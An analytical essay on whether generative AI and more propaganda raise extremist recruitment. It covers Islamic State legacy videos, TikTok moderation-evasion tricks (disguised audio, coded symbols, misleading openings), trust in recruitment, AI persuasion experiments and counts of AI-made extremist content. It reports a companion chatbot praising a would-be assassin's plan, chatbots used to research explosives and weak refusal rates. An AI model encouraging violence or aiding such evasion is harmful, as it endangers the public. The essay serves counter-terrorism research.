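Müller and Schwarz (2019) apply the same method to Facebook in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, published in a journal in 2021. They examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds were non-arson attacks on refugee housing, and 534 were assaults. They tracked 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks and measured weekly anti-refugee talk using posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party.

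When that talk increased, attacks rose most in places with many Facebook users. But places with many far-right Facebook users might also be quicker to violence when refugees are in the news, so Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook failed across Germany and at places where the internet went down locally. In both cases, the extra attacks in places with many Facebook users disappeared. To check that they weren't just measuring support for the AfD, they also estimated Facebook use from the number of local followers of Nutella's page and found the same pattern.

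The local outages are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper's summary statistics imply that they affected only about 300 of nearly 500,000 combinations of place and week. At the average rate of attacks, about two would have happened in those 300 even with the internet working, or somewhat more if the outages hit large towns. The national Facebook failures are stronger evidence because they cover about nine weeks in which some 270 attacks would normally have happened. But with so few weeks, anything else unusual about them could affect the result.

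The link between Facebook posts and attacks was weaker in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election crowded refugees out of the news. People had the same access to Facebook in those weeks, but their attention was elsewhere. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook helps existing hatred spread, not that it creates hatred. In a follow-up that supports this claim, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that a German law requiring platforms to remove illegal posts reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

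### What carries over to a banned group

These broadcasters all operated openly. RTLM's founders were close to the president, and after the April 1994 coup its broadcasters told listeners, correctly, that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis and taking their property. Refusing to take part could be dangerous, because militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. The Islamic State can't offer a sympathiser in Dhaka or Berlin anything like that protection, and he knows the police may be reading the same channel.

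RTLM was also the more popular of two national stations in a country where most people had no other source of news. The AfD was a legal party with more than 420,000 Facebook followers. A banned group has to find viewers on platforms that delete its accounts, among people with thousands of other things to watch. The estimates from Rwanda and Germany therefore probably overstate the effect of a clandestine group showing the same propaganda to one more person.

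The role of personal contact probably does carry over. If a few listeners could draw in people from the next village, a few viewers can recruit friends who have never seen a video. View counts don't include those friends. The effect of predisposition should carry over too, since propaganda for a banned movement also reaches some people who already agree with it and many more who find it repellent.

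The Nazi party before 1933 is the nearest equivalent to a banned movement, although it could hold rallies and print newspapers. It lost a noticeable share of its vote because it was kept off the radio, but it still grew. Platforms now exclude the Islamic State from almost every large medium, which should harm it more. These experiments also don't show whether distribution matters more than production, because researchers didn't observe in any of them what happened when the propagandists simply made more.

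### Ten-year-old videos

Old propaganda provides a rougher test that does involve a banned group. A video finished in 2015 has not improved since, so if it draws a large audience in 2026, new production can't be the reason. Its audience also shows whether a movement already has material that many people haven't seen.

Ayad found plenty of this legacy content around the turn of 2025 and 2026. The figures below are totals for single accounts.

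| What the account posted | Platform | Views | Average per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 snippets of official Islamic State videos | Facebook (Bengali) | 359,000 in one month | about 45,000 |
| 126 videos, mostly cut from official material | Facebook | more than 600,000 in about four months | about 4,800 |
| 90 videos supporting the Islamic State and other jihadist groups | Instagram | more than 709,000 | about 7,900 |
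| Snippets from the Islamic State's founding years | TikTok | more than 283,000 | not given |

On the Bengali profile, a clip of an elderly suicide bomber received 71,000 views in 18 hours. The most popular of the 90 Instagram videos used recordings of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who died in 2006, and Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, who died in 2016.

The stock is very large compared with the rate at which supporters use it. Milton's collection of 875 official videos covers only January 2015 to August 2016. If each video yields ten short clips, an account posting eight a month, like the Bengali profile, would need about 90 years to post all 8,750. Even at a hundred a month, it would take about seven years. The archive is also new to many viewers because they are young. Someone who is 18 in 2026 was about seven when the Islamic State's media output peaked.

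The counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests. ISD was describing a sample of accounts and naturally picked out striking ones, and it doesn't report how many views a typical Islamic State clip gets. Some of the viewers were researchers, opponents or people who scrolled on within seconds. Some of the videos had also been edited, so somebody had to choose a moment, cut the film down, add a caption or turn it into a meme. The footage is free, but repackaging it takes work, and AI can reduce that work. The counts show that a shortage of footage is not what keeps these accounts small, but they show much less about whether a shortage of editors does.

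The Telegram channel that an Islamic State news outlet took over in October 2025 shows more clearly how much audience size can vary for the same material. The outlet reposted the group's official news releases under its own brand. The largest WhatsApp channel in Ayad's sample also passed on official news and had been running since July 2024, but it had just over 5,000 subscribers. The Telegram channel had about 286,000, some 57 times as many, because it came with the followers of the couple who had used it before. No plausible improvement in the quality or quantity of news bulletins would have produced an audience that large in a few months.

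### Posts for people who follow no one

The Bengali profile had just over 13,000 followers, while its clips averaged about 45,000 views. Followers alone would have had to watch each clip more than three times on average to produce that many views, so most of the views probably came from people who didn't follow the account.

On early Twitter, a post went first to followers, who might pass it on, and Telegram channels still work this way. A recommender feed instead typically shows a new video to a small number of users, measures whether they watch to the end, like it or share it, and shows it to more people if they do. An uploader with no followers can therefore reach viewers who follow nobody. TikTok built its service around such a feed, and Facebook and Instagram now show users many posts from strangers.

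This weakens one effect of takedowns on banned groups. A supporter who loses an account with 5,000 followers can upload the same clip from a new one, and it may still reach an audience through the feed. But the platform also gains control, because it decides what the feed shows and can stop recommending a clip without removing it.

Karo, Divon and Hallinan (2026), in *The TikTok Caliphate*, tested how readily TikTok's feed would supply jihadist material. Using an anonymous research account, they searched for and engaged with relevant hashtags, symbols and names so that the recommendation system would register an interest in jihadism. Between January and July 2024 they collected more than 300 videos supporting the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and related groups. They identified five ways the videos avoided moderation: disguised audio, memes, blurred images, coded symbols, and openings that hid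 what was coming. Some began with football highlights or holiday fireworks, most likely to hold viewers who were not looking for jihadist propaganda.

According to a summary of *The TikTok caliphate*, only 25 of the original videos were still accessible in October 2025. If that is right, more than nine in ten had been removed, either by TikTok or by the uploaders. This is weak evidence of strong moderation, because the check came at least fifteen months after the researchers saw the videos. A TikTok video often gets most of its views in its first days, so removing it after a month may barely reduce its reach. It would be more useful to know how many views each video had when it disappeared.

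The experiment also shows only what TikTok serves to a user who has made an effort to look like a sympathiser, not how often such videos appear in the feed of a teenager who has never searched for them. If they rarely appear there, the feed mainly makes it easier to supply propaganda to people who are already interested, but if they often do, it lets banned groups reach strangers, which has been hardest for them since they lost Twitter.

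### When fresh material does count

The case against production being the main constraint is also weakest for recommender feeds, because a feed may reward new uploads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feed shows every new clip to 300 people. One clip in ten does well enough to reach another 3,000, one in a hundred a further 30,000, and one in a thousand a further 300,000. The average clip then gets 300 + 300 + 300 + 300 = 1,200 views, even if the uploader has no followers.

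Under these rules, each new clip has a separate, small chance of reaching the largest audience. A supporter who uploads 100 clips has about a 10% chance that at least one will do so, and with 1,000 clips the chance is about 63%. Expected views rise in proportion to the number of clips, so the elasticity of reach is 1 and the alarmed account is right.

A propagandist probably gets less reach on real feeds than if each clip had an independent chance of spreading. If viewers dislike the message, they will skip most of a clip's thousand variants. A clip that reaches 300,000 strangers will also get far more user reports than one that reaches 300, so moderators are more likely to remove the rare hits that bring in much of the audience. Uploading 1,000 clips also requires accounts, which platforms close.

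An old clip also has a chance of spreading widely, as the accounts in Ayad's survey show. A new one would probably do better, since hash matching can catch exact copies of old files and viewers may stop for something they haven't seen before. Supporters on TikTok are already making new versions. Some rebuild famous Islamic State videos inside the game Roblox, and one such creator got 26,700 views for a video with specially recorded Arabic audio. Others use AI. The TikTok account that posted snippets of the old videos drew ten times as many views as that Roblox video, but that compares a whole account with a single clip. TikTok could find out whether new clips do better by comparing the first day's views of old and new clips from the same accounts.

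Old material is also useless for responding to new events. In late January 2026, reports spread that Islamic State detainees had escaped from camps in Syria. Supporters circulated voice notes asking for help, shared phone numbers for escapees and asked for men with pickup trucks. These appeals had to be new, but they needed no editor, designer or translator, only someone with a phone and groups where people would see them.

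## Judging who is believed, and what turns a viewer into a recruit

A supporter who heard the January 2026 voice notes asking for men with pickup trucks had to decide whether the speaker was helping escaped detainees or working for the police, and couldn't tell from the recording. People in a banned movement have this problem with every new contact. Recruiters have it too, because an eager young man who writes to them may be an informer.

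A movement can therefore have plenty of material and a large audience and still gain few members. More propaganda doesn't make a stranger more trustworthy, and it may make him less so if anyone can produce convincing propaganda.

### Signs that are hard to fake

In *The recruiter's dilemma* (2013), the Norwegian researcher Thomas Hegghammer treats recruitment as a trust game. A recruiter wants people who are willing to fight, loyal and careful, but he can't see these qualities directly. He has to rely on signs of them, which a spy can learn to imitate. The useful signs are those a sincere recruit can show but a spy would find hard to fake. A battle wound from Afghanistan is therefore better evidence than praise for Osama bin Laden, which any spy can offer.

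Hegghammer applied the idea to al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia, active between 2002 and 2006. He collected the names of 260 people from its publications and other sources, and looked closely at the 69 best-known fighters. At least 38 of them had already been to a jihad abroad. Recruiters met candidates at veterans' gatherings in private homes and at private lectures by radical preachers. They steered the conversation towards foreign wars and listened for the place names, weapons knowledge, hymns and poems that a veteran would know. Someone who had never fought needed a veteran to vouch for him. Candidates then had to take a risk or make a sacrifice, such as lending a car to a wanted man or living full time in a training house.

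The branch also published 52 magazine issues, 18 films and 60 religious treatises. Its editors printed email addresses and invited readers to write, and some readers asked to join. But Hegghammer found no account of anyone joining through the internet. The leaders apologised for turning down online offers and told the applicants to form their own cells. One man who couldn't find collaborators carried out his attack alone.

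This is unusually direct evidence about what held the group back. Its propaganda had already attracted volunteers it would not accept, so another fifty issues would mostly have brought in more people to reject. But the evidence concerns one group in a police state twenty years ago. Most of it comes from biographies of dead members, whose writers had reason to emphasize heroic war records, and no recruiter has described how he chose. The advice to rejected applicants also shows a way around the group's selection, because a man can attack alone without anyone's approval.

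A group could lower its standards to take in more applicants, but its discipline could suffer. Hanson (2020), in *Good Times and Bad Apples*, argues that government crackdowns screen out low-quality recruits, while leniency lets them in. In India's north-east, Naga rebel groups gained resources and recruits but lost discipline and split. A movement flooded with applicants might likewise grow larger but weaker, though a few undisciplined recruits can still kill people.

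Trust was also scarce online. In a later chapter, *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, Hegghammer studied Arabic-language forums between 2006 and 2011. He found that direct recruitment was rare and that trust declined as policing increased. By 2014 people still used the forums, but mainly to share propaganda and argue about ideology. In a talk reported by the Yale Daily News, Hegghammer described government agents who posed as jihadists and lured radicals into plots that ended in arrest. He called sowing distrust a cost-effective way to fight terrorism. Efstathios Kalyvas, a political scientist at the same event, replied that the internet could still provide a first contact. The letters to the Saudi magazine support his point.

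*The Hidden Face of Jihadist Internet Forum Management* gives the alarmed side some support. It uses the private messages of the people who ran the Ansar Al Mujahideen forum between 2008 and 2010, which became available when Spain put the forum's webmaster on trial. The managers quarrelled with rival forums and were short of people and equipment. AI could do some of their work today, but the shortage was probably of trusted people, since a forum manager holds passwords and can identify other members.

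Forum members did have fairly high confidence that official propaganda was genuine, which Hegghammer attributes to the institutions that vetted it and to video formats that were hard to fake. Members also gave some credit to people who had visibly spent a lot of time on the movement. Generative AI makes both video and visible time spent less reliable as evidence, because anyone can now clone a leader's voice or invent a fighter, and a bot can post every day for three years. This helps police officers as much as propagandists. As video becomes less convincing, vetting becomes more valuable, and AI does little to increase the amount of vetting available.

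Working on propaganda was a sign of commitment. Biographies of Saudi recruits who had never fought abroad stressed their fundraising and internet propaganda instead. A volunteer who spends 200 hours on subtitles, perhaps at the risk of prison, shows his commitment. If software does the job in an afternoon, the movement learns much less about him.

### Guarding the name

On 15 July 2018 the Islamic State told its followers, in a notice quoted by Milton, that "no content whatsoever" could be attributed to the group unless it came through the central media office's official platforms. The group's official output had just reached its low point, while supporters were making more than ever. If its leaders had been desperate for material, they could have adopted some of the supporters' work, but they disowned all of it.

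The group may have been reacting to forgeries or to its own dissidents, so the notice doesn't prove that it thought it had enough material. The notice does show that the group put control of its name above volume even when output was at its lowest. It also did not count the Amaq news agency as an official platform, which left the group some room for error. Amaq had claimed attacks that the group apparently had nothing to do with, including the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, and such mistakes do the group less harm when they come from an agency with no formal tie to its leadership.

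The media offices had trouble trusting one another too. Leaked letters from spring 2017 describe a film the Raqqa office was supposed to deliver for a series. By early May, work had stopped because of a dispute between Amaq and al-Furqan, one of the group's central media institutions. Security officials were also seeking permission to investigate three of the province's cameramen, one of whom had relatives in enemy territory. The film had still not appeared by September. The battle for the city, which began in June, would have delayed any film, but the dispute had already stopped this one while the office still had crews and footage.

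Baele and Brace name two ways generated content could damage a movement's credibility. **Legitimacy hazard** is the danger that a group or preacher loses authority when followers discover that a machine produced material the group or preacher had presented as their own. **Authenticity depletion** is the gradual loss of appeal from relying too heavily on synthetic material, which makes a group seem hollow even to people who care little about credentials.

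In CTC Sentinel (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin object that legitimacy hazard and authenticity depletion are hard to tell apart. They do overlap, but they would grow differently. Legitimacy hazard depends on being found out, so a single religious ruling exposed as a chatbot's work could ruin a preacher. Authenticity depletion depends on the share of output that is synthetic and can happen without a scandal. It would be the relevant risk for a supporter outlet posting ten times as many images, because each extra image would make the rest slightly less attractive.

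Baele and Brace expect a group like the Islamic State to keep AI away from religious edicts and poetry and to use it for secondary work, such as supporters' social media posts. They also expect a group that is losing ground to take more risks. Movements without religious authorities have less to lose by using AI. On 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum full of racist material, users have no scholarly reputation to protect, and newcomers can post without anyone vouching for them. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on the board's posts and let it post there. Regular users couldn't work out why the board had suddenly become so busy.

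Nobody seems to have measured either effect on a real movement's followers. A channel's administrators could measure them by comparing how many people leave or mute the channel after generated posts and after ordinary ones. Until somebody does, the two risks are plausible reasons why the elasticity of reach might be low, but they aren't evidence that it is.

### What the movements say about AI

Islamic State supporters disagreed about AI when they began to use it openly. After the attack on Crocus City Hall in March 2024, one of them posted a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter to the supporters' chat server. Broekaert and Clarke describe the argument that followed over whether Muslims could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. Later bulletins blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect the prohibition on making images of living beings.

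The Khorasan branch was the first to issue guidance. In June 2025 its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, called AI *fard al-ayn*, a personal duty for every Muslim. Jihadist ideologues often use the same category for the duty to fight in defence of Muslim land. The publishers soon withdrew the term, calling it a mistake, and some researchers attribute the withdrawal to ridicule from other jihadists. The publishers left the rest of the article in place, and the next issue had another bulletin about AI.

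Broekaert and Clarke thought the advice was amateurish. Most of it concerned privacy and choosing a chatbot, and one suggested use was getting ideas for a modest fashion business. The writers mentioned media campaigns and translation but did not explain how to do either. A detection tool rated one passage as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but if this one was right, the branch used a chatbot to help write religious guidance about chatbots. The withdrawn ruling is the closest thing on record to a legitimacy hazard, although the ridicule seems to have been about the doctrine, not about who or what wrote it.

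Al-Qaeda's supporters have been just as willing to experiment with AI. ADF Magazine reports that the Islamic Media Cooperation Council, a group associated with al-Qaeda, announced an AI workshop in February 2024. The same year another al-Qaeda outlet published a guide to chatbots. In an Asia Times article comparing the two movements, Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, found that al-Qaeda channels had debated using AI for religious research, with some posts arguing that relying on it showed ignorance. Militants had also warned that deepfakes could be used to infiltrate or manipulate their discussions. In 2025 one outlet published Arabic translations of Western essays on whether AI changes the nature of war.

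Harmouch concludes that the Islamic State adopts technology fast and corrects its doctrine afterwards, while al-Qaeda is more patient. Her evidence comes from what the two movements publish, and she notes that both use AI for much the same practical purposes. The young supporters who make most of the AI-generated content often ignore guidance, so it may have little influence on them.

In an unpublished 2026 paper cited in the CTC Sentinel article, Hegghammer observes that jihadists do not appear to be using generative AI, and suggests that they have no operational need for it. The observation is more plausible for organised groups than for supporters, who clearly do use it for pictures, translations and news bulletins. If his explanation is right, organised groups ignore this easier way of making propaganda because making it isn't what holds them back.

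### What watching does

Once someone believes the material is genuine, the next question is whether it radicalises them. In *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) pooled 53 studies of 23 media-related factors. They separated cognitive radicalisation (supporting, justifying or being willing to use violence for a cause) from behavioural radicalisation (taking part in that violence).

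Only four of the 53 studies were experiments. In these, a single exposure to radicalising content moved people by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd, though the margin of error included zero. For people with aggressive personalities, the effect was about 0.13 standard deviations.

The other 49 studies recorded people's media use and their views or actions without controlling either. The correlations for radical content online were larger:

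| Contact with radical content online | Correlation with attitudes | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, such as coming across it | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active, such as seeking it out or posting it | 0.22 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. In the press notice *Does Media Exposure Influence an Individual's Risk of Radicalization?*, the researchers reported only small relationships between media and radical attitudes. Among people already radicalised, however, actively engaging with radical content and with other radicals online was associated with a markedly higher risk of violence. The researchers rated the evidence as low quality.

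Even the small experimental effect could support the alarmed side's case. Suppose that willingness to use violence follows a bell curve and that only people four standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000, ever act. Moving everybody up by 0.08 standard deviations would increase the number past that line by 40%. This assumes that the effect lasts and is the same for everyone, and neither is likely. The experiments measured attitudes, usually soon after exposure, and people can forget a video or react against it. Still, a tiny average effect doesn't rule out a noticeable effect on the number of attackers, who are rare.

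The correlations, by contrast, probably exaggerate the effect, because sympathisers look for the material. In a hypothetical population of 10,000, 100 people already sympathise with a movement. Sixty of them watch its videos, as do 198 of the other 9,900 people. Only five people, all sympathisers, will turn violent, whatever they watch, and three of them are viewers. Three of the 258 viewers therefore turn violent, compared with two of the 9,742 non-viewers. The rate is nearly 57 times as high among viewers, although the videos had no effect on anyone.

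A video's content also affects whether it wins support. In a 2022 paper, Mitts, Gregoire Phillips and Barbara Walter studied how Twitter users responded to Islamic State propaganda. Support for the group rose after videos that promised material, spiritual or social benefits to people who joined, and fell after videos of brutal violence. Only the most extreme supporters responded well to the brutality. The study measured what people posted, and posting is a much smaller step than travelling to Syria to join. But the finding suggests that releasing more propaganda can reduce support if the content repels most viewers. It also helps explain why losing territory hurt the group's propaganda, since the most persuasive videos showed a life that the group could no longer offer.

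Studies of convicted offenders show that they combined internet use with offline activity. Whittaker (2022), in *Online radicalisation*, found that Islamic State offenders in the United States between 2012 and 2018 consumed propaganda almost exclusively online, including official videos, al-Qaeda's output and old sermons by Anwar al-Awlaki. A 2017 study by Paul Gill and colleagues of 223 people convicted in Britain found that those who had learned online were far more likely than the others to have met fellow extremists in person, so online learning accompanied personal contact rather than replacing it.

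Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall reviewed professional risk assessments of 235 convicted extremists in England and Wales. The assessors judged those who had radicalised mainly online to be the least committed to a group or cause, and the least willing and able to commit violence. Some of that gap may exist because people can go to prison for sharing a file, and many online offenders have done nothing more. This study and a 2025 one by Sandy Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, on which kinds of internet use predict an attack, compare convicted people with one another, so they can't show how many people watched the same videos and did nothing.

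### Friends, brothers and references

The strongest pattern in research on recruitment is that people join with or through someone they know. In Hegghammer's summary of the classic findings, Donatella della Porta showed that Italian left-wing militants of the 1970s joined in clusters and that most already had friends in the organisation, and Marc Sageman found the same for jihadists of the 1990s and 2000s.

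Personal ties seem to have remained important in recruitment for the war in Syria, when propaganda should have mattered most. Sean Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez mapped the connections of 99 Germans who went to fight in Syria and Iraq. They found strong support for personal ties as the explanation and little for radicalisation through social media. Of the 474 Western recruits that the research organisation New America listed in 2015, about a third had a family connection to jihad. The Islamic State's border officials completed forms for arriving fighters that had a space for the name of whoever had recommended them.

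These figures probably understate the role of videos, because investigators can establish that two men are brothers more easily than they can find out what the two watched together. Eight friends might also have watched on one phone, which a platform would count as a single view. Propaganda can give friends something to talk about and a reason to think that others like them are going. It is less able to create the friendships, which seem to determine which viewers leave.

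Contact that starts online often moves offline. GNET published interviews with jihadist sympathisers who had found spouses and partners this way. A high-status Islamist wrote to one of them, a convert in her thirties, to ask her to translate a text, and he soon crossed continents to marry her. Her case shows another effect of easy machine translation, because he would have had no reason to write to her if he had used a chatbot.

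Some recruiters have managed without local ties. Rachid Kassim, a Frenchman in Islamic State territory, used Telegram to encourage attacks in France. The two men who murdered the priest Jacques Hamel in Normandy in July 2016 were in contact with him and had met each other only days before the attack. Analysts call recruiters like Kassim virtual planners. There were few of them, each could coach only a limited number of people, and airstrikes killed several, including Kassim.

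### Could a chatbot do the talking?

Kassim's example leads to the best objection to everything above. If personal conversation turns viewers into recruits, and was limited because it needed a committed person, then AI that can befriend viewers and talk with them could remove the real bottleneck. The sceptics would then have shown only that more videos won't help. An article in International Policy Digest makes a version of this argument, saying that preachers and strategists had authority partly because they were scarce, and that AI can now copy their style and answer questions. Baele and Brace had already proposed the term "radicalizing chatbot" for a program whose long conversations shift a person's views towards extremism.

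An example with invented numbers shows how strong the objection is. If a virtual planner spends 40 hours on each prospect and works 2,000 hours a year, he can coach 50 people. If one in 25 carries out an attack, he causes two attacks a year. A chatbot's time is unlimited, so it could be a hundred times less effective per person and still cause two attacks by talking to 5,000 people.

Conversation with AI has changed people's minds in experiments. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online in 2025, against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

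Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger test in December 2025, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped much more, and the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. Terrorism researchers disagree about microtargeting, or tailoring messages to very small groups. Broekaert and Clarke think it highly likely that the Islamic State and its supporters will use AI for this, while the CTC Sentinel article calls such fears drastically overblown. The British result favours the article on tailoring, but it also supports the objection, because conversation itself made the models more persuasive.

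In early 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported another persuasion experiment, in which about 2,700 Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief in it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Newer models are probably at least as persuasive as the ones in these studies.

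Shifting opinions in these experiments is still very far from getting someone to join a violent group. The participants were paid to keep talking, whereas a movement would first have to find people willing to start talking to its chatbot, so it would still have the problem of reach. Most of the experiments measured opinions on a scale, often about issues on which people had no strong view. A person can move ten points on a tax question without risking anything, but joining the Islamic State can lead to prison or death.

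A chatbot also can't vouch for anyone. A careful supporter should assume that the police run any friendly chatbot that offers to put him in touch with fighters. Many of the Islamic State's Telegram bots only follow fixed rules, but Broekaert and Clarke expect more capable ones that coax users towards the group's ideology. Those bots would help a supporter learn what to believe, but a group that screens its members would still have to screen him. According to the CTC Sentinel article, nobody has yet shown how to automate a process as messy as radicalisation.

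Most of these obstacles disappear for someone who attacks alone. He needs no one to vouch for him, and he doesn't have to trust a movement's bot, because he can find companionship in an ordinary commercial chatbot. The objection therefore does little to explain how groups gain members, but it is much stronger as an explanation of how isolated people might come to act.

### Chatbots and attackers so far

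The clearest case of a chatbot encouraging an attacker is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth in revenge for a massacre that British-led troops had carried out in India in 1919. He belonged to no movement, and none had sent him the chatbot, Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. He discussed his plan with it, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Sarai did not give him the idea, because he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he created it. But it may have helped him to keep going in the last weeks, when a human friend might have objected.

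Other cases look similar in headlines but don't show a chatbot recruiting anyone. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old who admired the Islamic State. They found no imminent plot, only conversations in which he had shared fantasies of violence with ChatGPT and asked it about explosives. Asia Times reports that Indian investigators have accused an engineer of using YouTube and ChatGPT to research explosives for the car bomb that killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025. He allegedly belonged to a cell associated with al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, so he would have been using the chatbot for technical information after he had already joined. Before the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI's systems flagged the killer's conversations, but the company did not act on them properly. That missed warning is not evidence that the chatbot recruited or persuaded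 the killer.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp rise in cases. Some rise was certain, because people now use chatbots for work they used to do with search engines. If a third of young men use a chatbot every week, investigators will find chatbot use on about a third of young attackers' phones even if it influenced none of them. To establish influence, police files would have to show, for example, that a suspect had no interest in violence until he began talking to a chatbot, or that he had given up a plan and returned to it after a chatbot encouraged him. Chail's case comes closest, but it only partly fits the second description.

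Safeguards are too weak to rule out more such cases. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested AI models with prompts from real terrorism cases, and the models refused only 57% of them. AI companies say their protections have since improved. In April 2026 the crisis-support company Throughline announced a feature for OpenAI that directs people who show signs of radicalisation to help from humans and chatbots, but it won't reach people who run open models on their own computers.

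## Measuring what generated content has added

Extremists have had cheap tools for generating text and images since late 2022, and good video tools followed within about two years. If a shortage of material had been holding their movements back, output and audiences should both have risen noticeably by now. Researchers have counted AI-generated content several times, and one study followed a propaganda website as it switched to AI.

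### The record since 2023

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-made items from terrorists and other violent extremists. That was a small fraction of what it collects in a year. Its director, Adam Hadley, was still worried. According to The Jerusalem Post, he saw a sudden surge of such material around the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun a month earlier. If the amount started near zero, it could surge and still be a small share of the total.

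In February 2024, GNET published a narrower count of 286 pieces of visual propaganda, made or enhanced with AI, that accounts supporting the Islamic State had created or shared. The group's official media would have released that many visual items in under three weeks at the rate Milton recorded for 2015 and 2016. The collection was preliminary and surely missed a good deal, but even ten times as many items would have matched only about six months of official output at that rate.

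The news bulletins with a synthetic presenter that began to appear in spring 2024 attracted more attention. One Islamic State supporter posted ten of them. GNET saw them as an attempt to launch a new brand that looked like an official media house. The words came from bulletins Islamic State had already published, and AI supplied only a face, a voice and a studio.

The format did not become widespread. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) found that extremists still made propaganda mainly with ordinary audio, video and image editing. He saw little evidence that terrorist material online had surged, that it was better targeted at new audiences, or that audiences responded more warmly to AI-made items.

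Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who took up generative AI much faster and use it for fraud, fake identity documents and sexual images of children. From this comparison, he argues that a lack of skill or money is unlikely to explain terrorists' slowness, because the tools are free and easy to use. Good moderation is also unlikely to explain it, because moderators would have to be stopping AI-made propaganda while failing to stop the ordinary kind. He suggests that terrorists' existing methods may work well enough. He doesn't discuss how differently the two groups benefit from producing more. A fraudster who writes ten times as many convincing messages earns more money within days, whereas a propagandist who makes ten times as many posters may see no benefit.

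| Period | What researchers counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| To November 2023 | AI-made items in Tech Against Terrorism's archive, all movements | More than 5,000 |
| To February 2024 | AI-made or AI-enhanced visual items from Islamic State supporters | 286 |
| Spring 2024 | Bulletins with a synthetic newsreader by one supporter | 10 |
| January to May 2025 | Share of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities that contained generated content | About 2% |
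| Six months to September 2026 | AI-made videos on TikTok featuring jihadist attackers or ideologues | 150 |

Each row counts something different, so the figures don't form a growth curve. Only the fourth row gives generated content as a share of everything posted.

### Fans, trolls and supporters on TikTok

The last row comes from ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026). Slop is the common name for low-quality AI material, usually made in bulk. Over six months, ISD's researchers found 150 such videos on 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. The same searches found only a little on Instagram and Facebook.

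Most of these videos look nothing like the Islamic State's own films. The most popular ones featured Zahran Hashim, the preacher behind the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed 269 people. Their makers put him into templates that millions of ordinary users apply to themselves, such as one that places a person in a football crowd. Others showed attackers performing dances popular on TikTok.

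ISD divides the makers into three types. "Purists" support the Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group, and remake its propaganda in popular formats so that other communities will watch and share it. The second type comes from online fandoms of mass killers, particularly a circle that celebrates the murder of Christians. Its members mostly want to taunt victims, and present this as revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the Christchurch shootings. Some of them also admire Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group unconnected to jihadism, so they evidently admire the killing whatever its cause. The third type consists of trolls with no fixed ideology who post whatever gets a reaction.

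ISD does not say how the 5.4 million views divide among the three, so the number that went to people promoting a movement is unknown, but figures for one purist account give some indication. Between June and August 2026 it posted 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda, which collected just over 137,000 views, or about 5,500 each. The average for all 150 videos was 36,000, and a single clip of Hashim in a football crowd beside the Christchurch gunman got 187,000. The account's remakes therefore got far fewer views than the jokes, and about as many as the old videos in Ayad's survey, which averaged 4,800 views on one Facebook account and 7,900 on one Instagram account. This compares individual accounts on different platforms, but nothing here suggests that AI remakes reach many more people than the originals.

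The accounts also posted surprisingly little. If the 150 videos include the 25 cartoons, ISD found an average of fewer than two from each of the other 70 accounts. Some accounts certainly posted more than the researchers saw, but hardly anyone in this sample seems to have tried to make the hundreds of short videos that one person can now produce.

ISD's method probably makes the average audience look larger than it was. The researchers searched for attackers' names and related hashtags, and also watched what TikTok recommended. A recommender feed mostly shows videos that are already doing well, so clips with forty views were less likely to get into the sample. After the researchers had watched five videos of the kind they were studying, without liking or following anything, TikTok began recommending more of them.

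TikTok was slow to act. On 2 September, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active, and all had gone by 8 September, the day ISD published its article. By then the videos had been seen millions of times. ISD had probably alerted TikTok, though it doesn't say so in the article.

This audience matters even though it cares little for doctrine. ISD quotes the United Nations team that monitors the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which reported some evidence that ideology matters less in recruiting younger people and that "the appeal to violence itself" can mobilise people. A teenager uninterested in the caliphate may still admire a man who killed 269 people. View counts can't show whether the videos created that admiration or only entertained people who already felt it.

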